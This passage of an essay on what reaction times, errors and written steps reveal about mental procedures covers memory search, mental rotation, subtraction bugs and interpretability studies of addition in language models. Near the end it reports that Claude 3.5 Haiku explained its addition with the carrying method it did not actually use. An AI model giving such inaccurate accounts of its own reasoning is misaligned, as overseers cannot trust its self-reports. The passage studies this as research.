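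Factorial designs avoid this by keeping the number of items fixed and varying how hard each one is. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* sets out the smallest version. A person memorises two items and then sees a test item that matches neither, so both comparisons are necessary. Each memorised item is either unlike the test item, and quick to reject, or similar to it, and slow to reject. Suppose that a quick rejection takes 40 milliseconds at full capacity and a slow one 60. The search times for the four combinations are then:

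| First item | Second item | Serial | Parallel, separate capacities | Parallel, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Quick | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Quick | Slow | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Slow | Quick | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Slow | Slow | 120 | 60 | 120 |

In the serial search, making the second item harder adds 20 milliseconds whether the first item is quick or slow. In the parallel search with separate capacities, it adds 20 milliseconds if the first item is quick and nothing if the first item is slow, because the person is still waiting for the slow one. Researchers subtract the effect with a quick first item from the effect with a slow first item. The result, called the interaction contrast, is 20 − 20 = 0 for the serial search and 0 − 20 = −20 for the parallel one. Real times vary from trial to trial, but Townsend reports a proof that the contrast stays negative for all independent parallel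 processes in which every comparison has to finish.

The test assumes selective influence, meaning that an item's difficulty affects only the processing of that item. A parallel search with shared capacity violates this assumption, because a harder item keeps its share of the capacity for longer and so delays the other. With one quick and one slow item, each comparison starts with half the capacity, so the quick one takes 80 milliseconds instead of 40. By then the slow comparison has done 40 milliseconds' worth of work, and it does the remaining 20 at full capacity, for a total of 100. The totals match the serial ones in every row. A negative contrast counts strongly against a serial search if selective influence holds, but a contrast of zero does not rule out a parallel search with shared capacity.

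Researchers in Belgrade used this design with five people, who memorised two nonsense words and then judged a third that sounded either similar to them or different. One person's contrasts were close to zero throughout, while another's were −37 and −43 milliseconds, which points to a parallel search. The other three appeared to search serially when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list, but in parallel when it came after 2 seconds, the delay in Sternberg's first experiment. Averaging all five would have suggested that everyone searched serially, so a straight line through group averages could conceal several ways of searching. However, five people are too few to establish how the delay affects the search, and results for two items may not carry over to six.

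Townsend also describes a test in which every item on display is a target. A serial search that stops at the first match takes the same time however many targets there are. Many parallel searches get faster with more targets, because the quickest comparison decides the answer. Townsend judged that the results, which came from visual displays, mostly favoured parallel search. But a parallel search with shared capacity again produces the same pattern as a serial one, because its first comparison takes the same average time to finish however many items there are.

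Interrupting the search could distinguish even these two procedures, because it would give evidence about their intermediate states, which is where they differ. A serial search leaves at most one item partly processed, so a person who has to answer early should confuse at most one item with something similar, apart from chance errors, whereas a parallel search can leave several items partly processed. Interruption would not distinguish a parallel search from one that switches rapidly between unfinished items.

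Defenders of serial exhaustive search reply that many apparent counterexamples come from changes to Sternberg's procedure, such as showing the whole list at once or testing people only half a second after it ends. Some changes, however, have little effect on the profile. Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, compared people who had to recall the digits in order with people who did not. The recall group was consistently slower, but the relationship between list length and average response time was practically the same in both groups. The straight-line increase in response time with list length is well established, at least under conditions like Sternberg's, but researchers still disagree about whether the search is serial.

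### What a reaction time measures

Pylyshyn distinguishes three ways to interpret a reaction time. It could be one more response for a model to predict, the duration of a type of mental event, or an index of how many resources a process uses, and he accepts only the last interpretation.

If reaction time were just another response for a model to reproduce, a program could look up the test digit in one step and print "yes" along with the number 397 + 38s, where s is the number of digits in the list. It would fit Sternberg's averages almost perfectly without searching the list. Pylyshyn would not accept it as a model of the mental process, because it takes as many steps for six digits as for one, and the number it prints is unrelated to how it finds the answer. He wants a model that finds the answer the way a person does and takes longer on longer lists because they require more work.

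Treating reaction time as the duration of a mental event confuses types with tokens. Thinking that 2 + 3 = 5 is a type of event, and each occasion on which someone thinks it is a token of that type. Every token happens in some brain and lasts for some time. Pylyshyn sees no reason to assume in advance that all the tokens last equally long, just as there is no reason to assume that they all have the same temperature. *The Place of Time in Cognition* makes the same point about dividing 256 by 16. Even if every system that can do this division took the same amount of time, that duration would be a property of the physical systems, not of division as a mental process.

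According to Pylyshyn, reaction time can serve as an index of resource use only if it is proportional to the number of basic steps, or at least increases whenever the number of steps does. The weaker requirement is enough to conclude that a six-digit list takes more steps than a three-digit list, but it doesn't establish Sternberg's claim that every extra digit adds one comparison of the same average length. Each digit could add more steps than the last while the steps became faster, and the plot of reaction time against list length could still be a straight line.

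### From steps to milliseconds

Buller's condition for connecting steps with milliseconds is that each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state. Philosophers call this view type physicalism. Many of them accept only the weaker token physicalism, which holds that every occurrence of a computational state is some brain state, but that two occurrences of the same computational state may be brain states of different types.

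Token physicalism allows a theory to assign more steps to the problem that people solve faster, because those steps may happen in faster brain processes. This would still be possible if every step had to be the firing of one neuron. Buller cites firing times of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of neuron, so fourteen fast firings would take 2.8 milliseconds and ten slow ones would take 5.

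One reply is that this might happen once but is unlikely to happen on every trial with every person. Buller agrees, but asks why anyone should expect regular times at all. He argues that if the same computational step can be a different type of brain event on each occasion, regular times would be an accident, whereas type physicalism would explain them. Since cognitive scientists do rely on timing, he takes their practice as some evidence for type physicalism. He also wants each theory to specify brain states, which would let researchers calculate the expected times before they run the experiment.

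Pylyshyn needs only a weaker assumption, which he thinks might turn out to be true of people, that each occurrence of a basic operation takes roughly the same time. Operations can take the same time without being physically alike. In a computer, for example, every addition can take one clock tick even if different circuits perform different additions. Buller's argument overlooks this possibility that regular times have a systematic cause without type physicalism. Buller could answer that a clock is part of the hardware, so the explanation still depends on physical facts. It does, but a psychologist can have evidence that an operation takes about the same time on each occurrence without knowing the physical cause.

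There is some evidence that memory search runs at a constant pace. Sternberg's two procedures gave almost the same slope. Vergauwe and Cowan (2014), in *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures*, found rates of about 35 to 40 milliseconds per item in four kinds of short-term memory task, and proposed that all four use one basic retrieval process. The pace varies between people (Sternberg estimated that their slopes had a standard deviation of 8 milliseconds) and between tasks (naming the next item in a list involved a search that took about 250 milliseconds per item). But comparing a list of three items with a list of six requires a constant pace only within one person and one task.

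The weaker assumption can also help when problems involve different operations, where Buller thinks theorists need to know which brain states are involved. Suppose that, according to a theory, problem A takes 10 comparisons, problem B takes 14 additions, and problem C takes 5 comparisons and 7 additions, all one after another. If each operation has its own constant duration, the time for C must be halfway between the times for A and B, even though nobody knows what those durations are. Suppose people take 500 milliseconds on A and 420 on B, after subtracting the time for seeing the problem and responding. The theorist can choose the two durations to fit these times, but that choice fixes the prediction for C at 460 milliseconds, so a result of 600 would count against the theory.

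However, assuming that comparisons take a constant time cannot settle whether people search memory serially. In a parallel search with shared capacity, a comparison takes longer on average in a list of six than in a list of two. This assumption rules out such a search in advance, so we cannot then use the straight line as evidence against it.

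## Rotating and scanning mental images

Five years after Sternberg's experiment, another straight-line result persuaded many psychologists that people can turn pictures in their heads. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape but faced different ways. In the rest, one was also a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". They couldn't answer by spotting a part that only one object had, because mirror images have the same parts.

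For matching pairs, the average time was about 1 second when both objects faced the same way. It rose to between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. The rise was a straight line for every person. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60 degrees a second, so the time for an angle of d degrees is about

1 + d/60 seconds

This gives 4 seconds for 180 degrees, which is at the fast end of the range, so the speed is only approximate. Knowing the axis and direction of the turn in advance shortened the times by no more than 20%, which suggests that people spent most of the time turning the image rather than planning the turn.

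Some of the matching pairs differed by a turn within the plane of the page, like a photograph turned on a table. Others differed by a turn in depth, which changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. Turns in depth should be harder for a procedure that worked on the flat drawings, but people were no slower on them. All eight participants said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could do this only up to a certain speed.

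Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, looked for a similar effect of distance. Eleven students memorised a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a tree, until they could draw each location to within 0.64 centimetres. They then pictured the map, focused on a named landmark and heard another word. If that word named a different landmark, they imagined a black speck flying straight there and pressed a button when it arrived. The landmarks formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Average response time rose linearly with distance on the original map, with a correlation of 0.97.

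People might have memorised the map as a list and taken longer when they had to go through more entries. To separate distance from the number of entries, the experimenters had twelve students picture three letters on a line and move their attention from one end to a named letter about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres away, with zero, one or two other letters on the way. Extra letters added time, but so did extra distance, even when there were no letters to pass, and a plain list can't explain that effect of distance.

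In another experiment, people imagined a simple face at half size, focused on the mouth and then checked whether the eyes were light or dark. When the correct answer was yes, every extra 2.54 centimetres between mouth and eyes on the original drawing added an average of 109 milliseconds to their response time, or about 43 milliseconds per centimetre.

A real object turning at a steady speed takes twice as long to turn 120 degrees as 60, because it passes through every angle in between. Many psychologists concluded that a mental image turns in the same way, and that places farther apart on a map are also farther apart in the mental image of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rotation findings seemed to challenge the view of the mind as a digital computer, because they gave analog representations an important role in thinking. An analog representation varies continuously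 with what it represents, as the height of mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature.

Later experiments gave some evidence that an imagined shape passes through intermediate positions as it turns. People began turning a shape in imagination and then saw a test shape at an unexpected angle. Their response times increased linearly with the difference between that angle and the one their image should have reached by then.

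### What people know about looking

Pylyshyn (2002) argues in *Mental imagery* that many such delays come from what people know about the world. When asked to imagine something, people try to reproduce what it would be like to see it. They know that a speck takes longer to fly farther, so they make the imagined flight last longer. He calls this knowledge tacit because people may use it without being able to state it. Similarly, someone who imagined a whole performance of the *Minute Waltz* in ten seconds would have misunderstood the task. If they took a minute, we would learn how long the piece lasts but very little about how the brain stores music.

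Pylyshyn compares this with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain sequence of long and short pulses. Someone could search the wiring for the cause and never find it, because the pulses are Morse code for English words and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box, with the same wiring, could send words from a language that doesn't have that rule.

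To tell the two kinds of cause apart, Pylyshyn asks whether a process changes in a rational way with what the person believes or wants. If it does, he calls it cognitively penetrable. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, he gives the example of someone who believes that an imagined object is very heavy and therefore imagines it moving slowly. A theorist has to mention the belief and what the person infers from it to explain the slowness, so the fixed architecture cannot fully explain it. A belief can also affect a process without making it cognitively penetrable. News of a tax audit may make a person's stomach secrete acid, but the acid then acts on food according to chemistry, whatever the person believes.

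Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning. They showed people a real map with lights at the landmarks, where one light came on as another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response time did not depend on the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave its compass direction from a second place. They had to imagine being at the second place, but the task did not draw attention to the journey there. Distance again had no effect.

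Kosslyn and colleagues had found something similar. They asked eleven other students only to decide, as quickly as possible, whether the second word named something on the map, and the correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09. They concluded that distance affects response times only when people consult their images, since anyone who remembers a list of the landmarks can answer this question without an image. The result also fits Pylyshyn's account, in which distance affects response times only when people imagine travelling.

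The experimenters told another group to zoom in on the first landmark until the rest of the map was out of view and to answer only after "seeing" the second. They did not mention scanning or a speck, yet the correlation was 0.89. This favours Kosslyn a little, though people also know that bringing something distant into view takes time.

Pylyshyn himself notes that if new instructions change the results of his test, the experimenter still has to show that the same part of the mind was at work both times. People who jump from light to light may be forming a new image at each one instead of scanning. His experiments show that people can go from place to place on an imagined map without the delay, but the delay could still come from a fixed mechanism whenever they do scan.

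Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) reply that tacit knowledge explains the findings incompletely at best, and that it is unclear what theory Pylyshyn would offer instead. An experiment by Finke and Pinker in 1982 supports the first point. Participants judged whether an arrow pointed at a dot they remembered. They correctly predicted that more distant dots would take longer, but they did not predict that the very nearest dots would also take extra time, so they could hardly have been acting out that delay. Pylyshyn suggests that another mechanism caused it, perhaps because attention works poorly on things that are close together.

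Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that how fast people scanned visible displays was highly correlated with how fast they scanned imagined ones. We would expect this if imagery uses the mechanisms of perception. We might also expect it if people imitate how they look at real displays, but then they would have to know their own scanning speed fairly well.

Rotation is harder to explain by tacit knowledge. Pylyshyn once argued that instructions and the form of the task could strongly influence both scanning and rotation, but in *Mental imagery* he writes that rotation is probably not cognitively penetrable and looks for a different explanation. Recordings of eye movements show that people look back and forth between the two objects and compare their parts. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and the difficulty of the comparison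 that followed. Hochberg and Gellman used simpler figures with distinctive landmarks and found that the angle made no difference. These results count against the idea that people rotate a rigid picture as a whole.

Pylyshyn suggests that people have limited working memory, so they update their representation of the object in small turns, perhaps a part at a time. Response times can easily increase in a straight line without anything moving through space. For example, to find the fourth letter after M, most people recite N, O, P, Q. Finding the eighth takes longer because they know the alphabet as a sequence and have to recite more of it.

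### Matching an image with a description

A description that changes in small steps would produce the same straight line as a turning picture. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argues that almost any theory of how the mind represents things has this problem, because a theory with a different representation can match all its predictions about behaviour, including reaction times. He counts the mimicry between serial and parallel search as another example.

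Anderson's argument starts from the fact that a representation does nothing by itself. A model also needs a process E to encode what the person sees, a process T to transform that encoding and a process D to turn the result into a response. Suppose one model uses images and a rival uses propositions, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "this line is twice as long as that one". Anderson then needs a translation, f, that gives every image its own description, and a reverse translation, f⁻¹, that recovers the image. He also requires the propositional model to encode each object as the description of the image that the image model would form.

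The rival can now copy every step of the image model. It translates its description into an image, transforms the image and translates the result back. Its own transformation, T*, is therefore

T*(description) = f(T(f⁻¹(description)))

After each step, the rival has a description of the same image that the first model has, so the two models reach the same answer in the same number of steps. To match the times as well, the rival must do three operations in the time the image model takes for one. If the image model takes about 167 milliseconds to turn an image by 10 degrees, the rival must do the turn and both translations in that time. Anderson allows the rival's operations to be faster because too little is known about the brain to rule this out.

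In practice the rival can often avoid going through images. Anderson's example is judging whether a tilted letter R is normal or mirror-reversed. The image model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid until the letter is upright. The rival stores a list of the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the directions of its main points. It turns the letter by changing only the numbers that give the directions.

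But a computer can subtract 180 from a number as quickly as it can subtract 10, so the rival would predict the same time for every turn. To reproduce Shepard and Metzler's line, a theorist also has to assume that each step changes the angle by a small fixed amount and takes the same time. The table shows the predicted times in seconds if a step takes a sixth of a second and everything else takes 1 second.

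| Angle between the objects | Steps of 10 degrees | Whole turn in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 120° | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 180° | 4.0 | 1.2 |

Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that small steps are an arbitrary addition to a model that uses descriptions. They argued that a 180-degree turn should be especially easy for such a model, since it only has to swap left with right and top with bottom. Anderson replied that small steps are just as arbitrary in an image model. A program that stores an image as a grid of points can calculate their positions after a 180-degree turn as easily as after a 10-degree turn. Both columns of the table therefore apply to both models. Unlike a real object, a computer's representation of an object can skip the angles in between unless the theorist adds a restriction.

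The result for turns in depth may even favour descriptions. Kosslyn's computer simulation, as Anderson describes it, stored an image as points in two dimensions. Those points alone aren't enough to work out how the object looks after a turn in depth. A description of positions in three dimensions can treat both kinds of turn alike.

Anderson's proof does not cover every pair of theories, because the rival must preserve all the distinctions that the first model makes. A list that records only the order of some letters doesn't meet this condition, since nobody could recover the distances from it. The experiment with letters on a line therefore counts against such a list. Behaviour can show what information people retain even if it can't show the format. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argues that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, partly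 because Anderson assumes that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. This objection is reasonable for theories that psychologists have developed separately, because they may well preserve different distinctions.

### Observations of two kinds

Pylyshyn replies that other sciences face the same problem. An unlimited number of theories fit any finite set of observations, and someone could keep believing that the earth is flat by making enough changes to physics. Scientists don't conclude that its shape is unknowable; they prefer theories that cover many observations without a new adjustment for each.

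Image theories need adjustments too. In the experiment with faces, an extra 2.54 centimetres added 109 milliseconds when people imagined the face at half size. At full size the image should have been twice as long, so the same distance should have added about 218 milliseconds, but the measured times did not fit this prediction. Kosslyn and colleagues then supposed that people had doubled the image's area instead, which would make lengths about 1.41 times as great and add about 154 milliseconds. That did not fit either. The average of the two predictions did fit, so they suggested that people had compromised between doubling the length and doubling the area.

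Pylyshyn answers more specifically by dividing observations of behaviour into two kinds. Primary observations are what a model has to output, such as the answers "same" and "different". Secondary observations are evidence about how the person produced those answers, such as reaction times or what people say while thinking aloud. He compares this with linguistics, where a grammar has to generate the sentences of a language but not speakers' judgments about them, which are evidence for the grammar. Similarly, a model of rotation doesn't have to output reaction times, but it has to do more work when the angle is larger.

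This rules out a model that gets the right answers but takes no more steps for larger angles. Anderson's rival model is still possible, because it takes a step whenever the image model does.

Pylyshyn's requirement of a fixed architecture is more of an obstacle. If a theorist treats a turn of 10 degrees as a basic operation, it has to remain one in other tasks, and it has to take about the same time whatever the figure or the person's beliefs. Pylyshyn found that the apparent speed of rotation varies with the figure and the comparison, which counts against treating the turning of a whole figure as a basic operation in either format. The requirement also restricts a rival theory in which people translate descriptions into images. If people can make such translations within a fraction of a second when they rotate objects, they should be able to do so in other tasks, where experimenters can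 look for it.

A theorist could still translate a whole architecture at once, giving every basic operation on images a counterpart on descriptions that takes the same time in every task and responds to beliefs in the same way. No behavioural experiment could distinguish the two systems. But if each translated operation counts as one step, they would be strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, because f matches their states one to one and in the same order. Anderson more or less accepts this consequence and agrees with people who feel that the distinction between two such models is almost meaningless.

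The two systems would still differ by Pylyshyn's own standard, which also requires them to use the same basic operations. His answer therefore removes much of the indeterminacy about the procedure but leaves some about the format. Reaction times are fairly good evidence that people do more work to compare objects that differ by larger angles, but much weaker evidence that they use something like a picture to do it.

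### Evidence from the brain

Anderson thought that direct observation of the brain could settle the matter, for example if researchers found a grid on its surface with a pattern matching the object a person was picturing. The evidence in 1978 was much less direct. Damage to the right side of the brain, for instance, tended to affect spatial abilities more than language, which is consistent with either format.

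Later researchers investigated whether imagining something activates the early visual cortex, which contains rough maps of the visual field. In their 2002 reply, Kosslyn and colleagues call knowledge of the brain crucial for settling the debate. Pylyshyn accepts that imagery and vision may well share some mechanisms, but denies that this makes images pictorial. He argues that even if all the reported findings were true, they would not show that people think with images laid out spatially in the brain. A mapped area could be active while other areas judge shapes and distances. To explain the scanning times, researchers would also need evidence that a greater distance on the cortical map causes the longer delay.

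People with lifelong aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, perform fairly typically on mental rotation tasks. The experience of watching an object turn therefore seems unnecessary for the task, which supports Pylyshyn's distrust of what people report about their images. But we cannot tell from similar scores whether people with aphantasia use the same representations as everyone else without being aware of them or solve the task by a different method.

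## Errors and intermediate steps in arithmetic, in children and language models

Reaction times can show that one problem takes more work than another, but not what the work is. In written arithmetic, researchers can also examine people's wrong answers and the steps they wrote down. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that he added at random. For 2975 + 1828 he answered 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. Working from the right, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17, and 3 for 2 + 1. The numbers came from a word problem he had understood, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

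John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called faulty procedures like this one bugs. They described their program BUGGY in 1978, and researchers used it and its successor, DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of children's tests. The researchers attributed a bug to a child only if it reproduced the child's answers to a whole test, digit for digit, apart from occasional slips such as 7 − 3 = 5.

### One subtraction, five procedures

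To work out 904 − 237 correctly, a child has to borrow, because 4 is smaller than 7. The tens column has nothing to borrow, so the child takes 1 from the 9 hundreds and changes the 0 to 9 and the 4 to 14. The columns are then 14 − 7 = 7, 9 − 3 = 6 and 8 − 2 = 6, giving 667.

A child with the bug Borrow-Across-Zero skips over the 0. The 9 becomes 8 and the 4 becomes 14, which gives 7 in the units column, but the 0 is still a 0. The tens column now needs a borrow as well, so the child reduces the 8 to 7 and works out 10 − 3 = 7. The hundreds column is 7 − 2 = 5, and the answer is 577. Other bugs give other answers:

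| Procedure | 652 − 138 | 904 − 237 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 514 | 667 |
| Skip over a 0 when borrowing | 514 | 577 |
| Change the 0 to 9 but take nothing from the hundreds | 514 | 767 |
| Take nothing from a 0, but still add ten to the units | 514 | 677 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 526 | 733 |

Four of the five procedures give the right answer to the first problem, so it does little to distinguish them, but all five give different answers to the second. A child who took longer on the second problem than on the first could be using any of the four procedures that borrow, so one wrong answer can be more informative about the child's procedure than the difference in time.

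### Missing rules and repairs

A list of bugs doesn't explain why children make these errors and not others. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, proposed that a child who lacks part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. They wrote correct subtraction as twelve rules and deleted them one at a time. Without the rule for borrowing from 0, for example, the child tries to take 1 from 0 and can't. The child might then give up on the problem, skip that step (which leads to 677 in the table), or abandon the borrowing and take the smaller digit from the larger in the column that needed it.

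The theory would explain nothing if every bug could have its own repair. It therefore requires any repair to be available wherever a child gets stuck, unless the repair produces something the child would recognise as wrong, such as a gap in the middle of the answer. Adding a repair to account for one bug then usually predicts several others, which may not exist.

The theory generated 33 procedures. Researchers had already observed 21 of them as bugs, one was correct, and ten had not been seen in any child's work. The remaining one was absurd because it borrowed perfectly but stopped after the units column. The catalogue held 89 bugs, so the theory left 68 unexplained. Assuming that children also get stuck under nine further conditions would raise the number explained to 43, but Brown and VanLehn had chosen those conditions to fit the data and left them out of the theory.

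The theory's predictions are better evidence. Within three months of the theory's first test, researchers had found six of the bugs it predicted. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) describes a later program that learned subtraction from a sequence of lessons and made repairs when it got stuck. VanLehn had to add 44 bugs to DEBUGGY's catalogue to describe the program's mistakes. When he then reanalysed the children's tests, he found six of the new bugs, two of them seven times each. Three human analysts had already searched the same tests for new bugs and missed these.

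Brown and VanLehn also saw a way to connect errors with timing. If improvising takes more resources than following a rule, a child should pause when first stuck, and the next step should be one of the possible repairs. They wrote that such pauses could support strong equivalence between their model and the child's processes. But they added that failing to find the pauses would not refute the theory, because repairing might be as quick as following rules.

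### How many children the bugs describe

In the largest set of tests that VanLehn reports, from 1,013 students, DEBUGGY found that 98 made no errors and 198 made only slips. It found bugs in 340 of the remaining 717 (47%) and could not analyse the other 377. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, similarly report that diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed. VanLehn attributes the failures mainly to students making too many slips, though some switched bugs during the test.

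Bugs are also less stable than the comparison with computer programs suggests. VanLehn analysed by hand the work of 67 students who took two matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Only three had the same bugs both times. Twelve got stuck at the same points on both days but improvised different ways to continue, and thirteen got stuck on one day at a point that gave them no trouble on the other. Most of the rest knew the correct procedure. The theory of repairs can explain the group of twelve, since the gap in their knowledge stayed the same and only the improvisation changed. Because these children's bugs may last only a day, a theorist looking for strong equivalence would have to model both the incomplete procedure and the improvising.

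The steps children write down give more evidence than the answer alone, but two procedures can share even those. To work out 503 − 86, many students change the 3 to 13, then the 0 to 10, then the 5 to 4 and finally the 10 to 9. VanLehn gives two procedures that produce exactly these marks:

- In the first, borrowing is a goal that can call itself. To borrow from the 0, the student starts a second borrow one column to the left, finishes it and then returns to the first.
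- In the second, the student moves left, adding ten to every 0, until there is a digit to borrow from, and then moves back to the right, taking 1 from each column.

The first procedure requires the student to keep track of unfinished goals, while the second requires remembering only where the borrowing began. Their written states match one to one, but their mental states don't, so they fail Buller's condition for strong equivalence. VanLehn chose the first because he argued that children add at most one new branch to a procedure per lesson, and the second procedure contains two. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on his theory of lessons and can't be checked from the subtraction itself.

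### Adults who remember and calculate

Adults rarely make mistakes in simple sums, so researchers have relied more on timing. People take longer to add 8 + 7 than 3 + 2, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman found that six- and seven-year-olds behaved as if they started from the larger number and counted up by the smaller, at about 400 milliseconds per count. Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but by only about 20 milliseconds per unit, so adults would have to count 50 numbers a second if they were using the same method.

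Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer and occasionally fall back on counting. If remembering takes the same time for every sum, and adults count at the children's pace of 400 milliseconds per unit on one problem in 20, their average time rises by 400/20 = 20 milliseconds per unit. The average times therefore fit a very fast count on every problem just as well as a slow count on a few. Alternatively, adults may always remember the answer, but take longer to remember large sums because they have practised them less.

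Researchers began asking people after each problem how they had solved it. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, adults reported remembering the answer to single-digit additions about 70% of the time. Otherwise, they said they counted or worked from an easier sum, such as treating 6 + 7 as 6 + 6 + 1. Robert Siegler (1987) found that young children's average times fitted counting up from the larger number, although the children reported using that method on only about a third of problems. The counting model predicted their times well on the problems where they reported counting up and poorly on the others. This is some reason to trust the reports, because the children could not have known how well the model would fit their times.

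Such reports still have limits. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what passes through their attention while they work, but not steps too fast or automatic to notice, and that explanations given afterwards may be reconstructions. Sternberg's students, for instance, reported rehearsing the list silently, although their search was too fast for that. Reports can also depend on how people are asked. In a 2001 experiment by Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft, instructions that favoured one method of simple arithmetic changed both the methods people reported and their response times.

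### Adding 36 and 59 inside a language model

With a language model, researchers can look at the intermediate states themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "36 + 59 =" without writing out any steps. They described the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features strengthen which others:

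1. Some features respond to the exact numbers, some to their rough size and some to their last digits.
2. On one path, the features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. This works like an entry in a memorised addition table.
3. On another path, features for rough size combine into an estimate that the sum is somewhere near 92.
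4. The two results together select 95. Only one of the ten numbers from 88 to 97 ends in 5.

The school method adds the units before settling the tens digit, because 3 + 5 is 8 and only the carried 1 makes it 9. The circuit estimates the size of the sum without first computing the last digit.

Errors might not have revealed this difference. A child who forgot to carry would answer 85, but so would the model if its estimate came out ten too low. The researchers could check their account of the model by suppressing features in the network and seeing whether the answer changed as expected. Nobody can run that test on a child, such as the boy who wrote 3191.

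When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts that describe the school method, but it had learned to add by predicting the answer directly. The explanation would have misled anyone who treated it as a think-aloud report. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers, however, can use those written steps to work out the answer.

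### Turning circles and rules of thumb

Other researchers have described addition in language models as the turning of circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that a model represents a number a by its size together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for four main periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair of values gives the position of a hand on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. Together with the steadily increasing size, the dials trace out a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, the model adds their turns on each dial, and whole turns drop out:

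| Period | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Turn for the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The last two digits are 95 |

The last dial would be enough on its own only if the model could read it very precisely, because one unit on that dial is just 3.6 degrees. An error of 11 degrees would turn 95 into 92. On the dial with period 10, one unit is 36 degrees, so the same error would not change the last digit. The model can therefore get 95 by combining a rough reading of the last dial with the exact last digit from the period-10 dial, much as the two paths in Anthropic's circuit combine to give 95.

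Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar division of work in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. The layers that process each token separately mainly estimated the size of the answer, while the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, mainly computed remainders. In one problem with the answer 108, one layer favoured even numbers and a later one helped determine the last digit.

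In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded instead that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure for addition. They found neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when the result lies between 150 and 180 or when a number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits the most rules.

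The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 has a period of 10, and many such neurons together could make up a dial. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading by identifying a small set of addition neurons in a Llama model and grouping them by period. The level-of-aggregation problem therefore arises even in a system where every multiplication can be inspected. But the accounts also make different predictions. Removing one rule of thumb should mainly affect the sums it covers, whereas damaging the period-10 dial should affect last digits generally.

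Pylyshyn required a basic operation to remain basic across tasks, and there is evidence that models reuse their machinery for addition. Anthropic's researchers found the feature for "6 and 9" active when the model was predicting the year a journal volume came out. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests cyclic concepts, such as the months. To find the month six months after August, Llama appears to add in base 10 rather than count in a cycle of 12, which would mean getting from 8 + 6 to 14 and then from 14 to February. The researchers located the periodic features using only addition problems. When they changed those features to encode a different number, the answers to the cyclic problems changed too. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the rule-of-thumb neurons do the same job for symbols, words and code.

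Two models can also learn the same sums in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and varied how the text was split into tokens. If a long number takes up several tokens of three digits each, the model has to find remainders after division by 1,000. For 742,618 + 105,907, the last token of the answer is 525, the remainder when 618 + 907 = 1,525 is divided by 1,000. Models trained this way developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation that appeared varied haphazardly with the optimiser, the method for adjusting the weights. Finding a circuit in one model is therefore weak evidence of how another model adds. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how these models do arithmetic.

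### Which human procedure to compare

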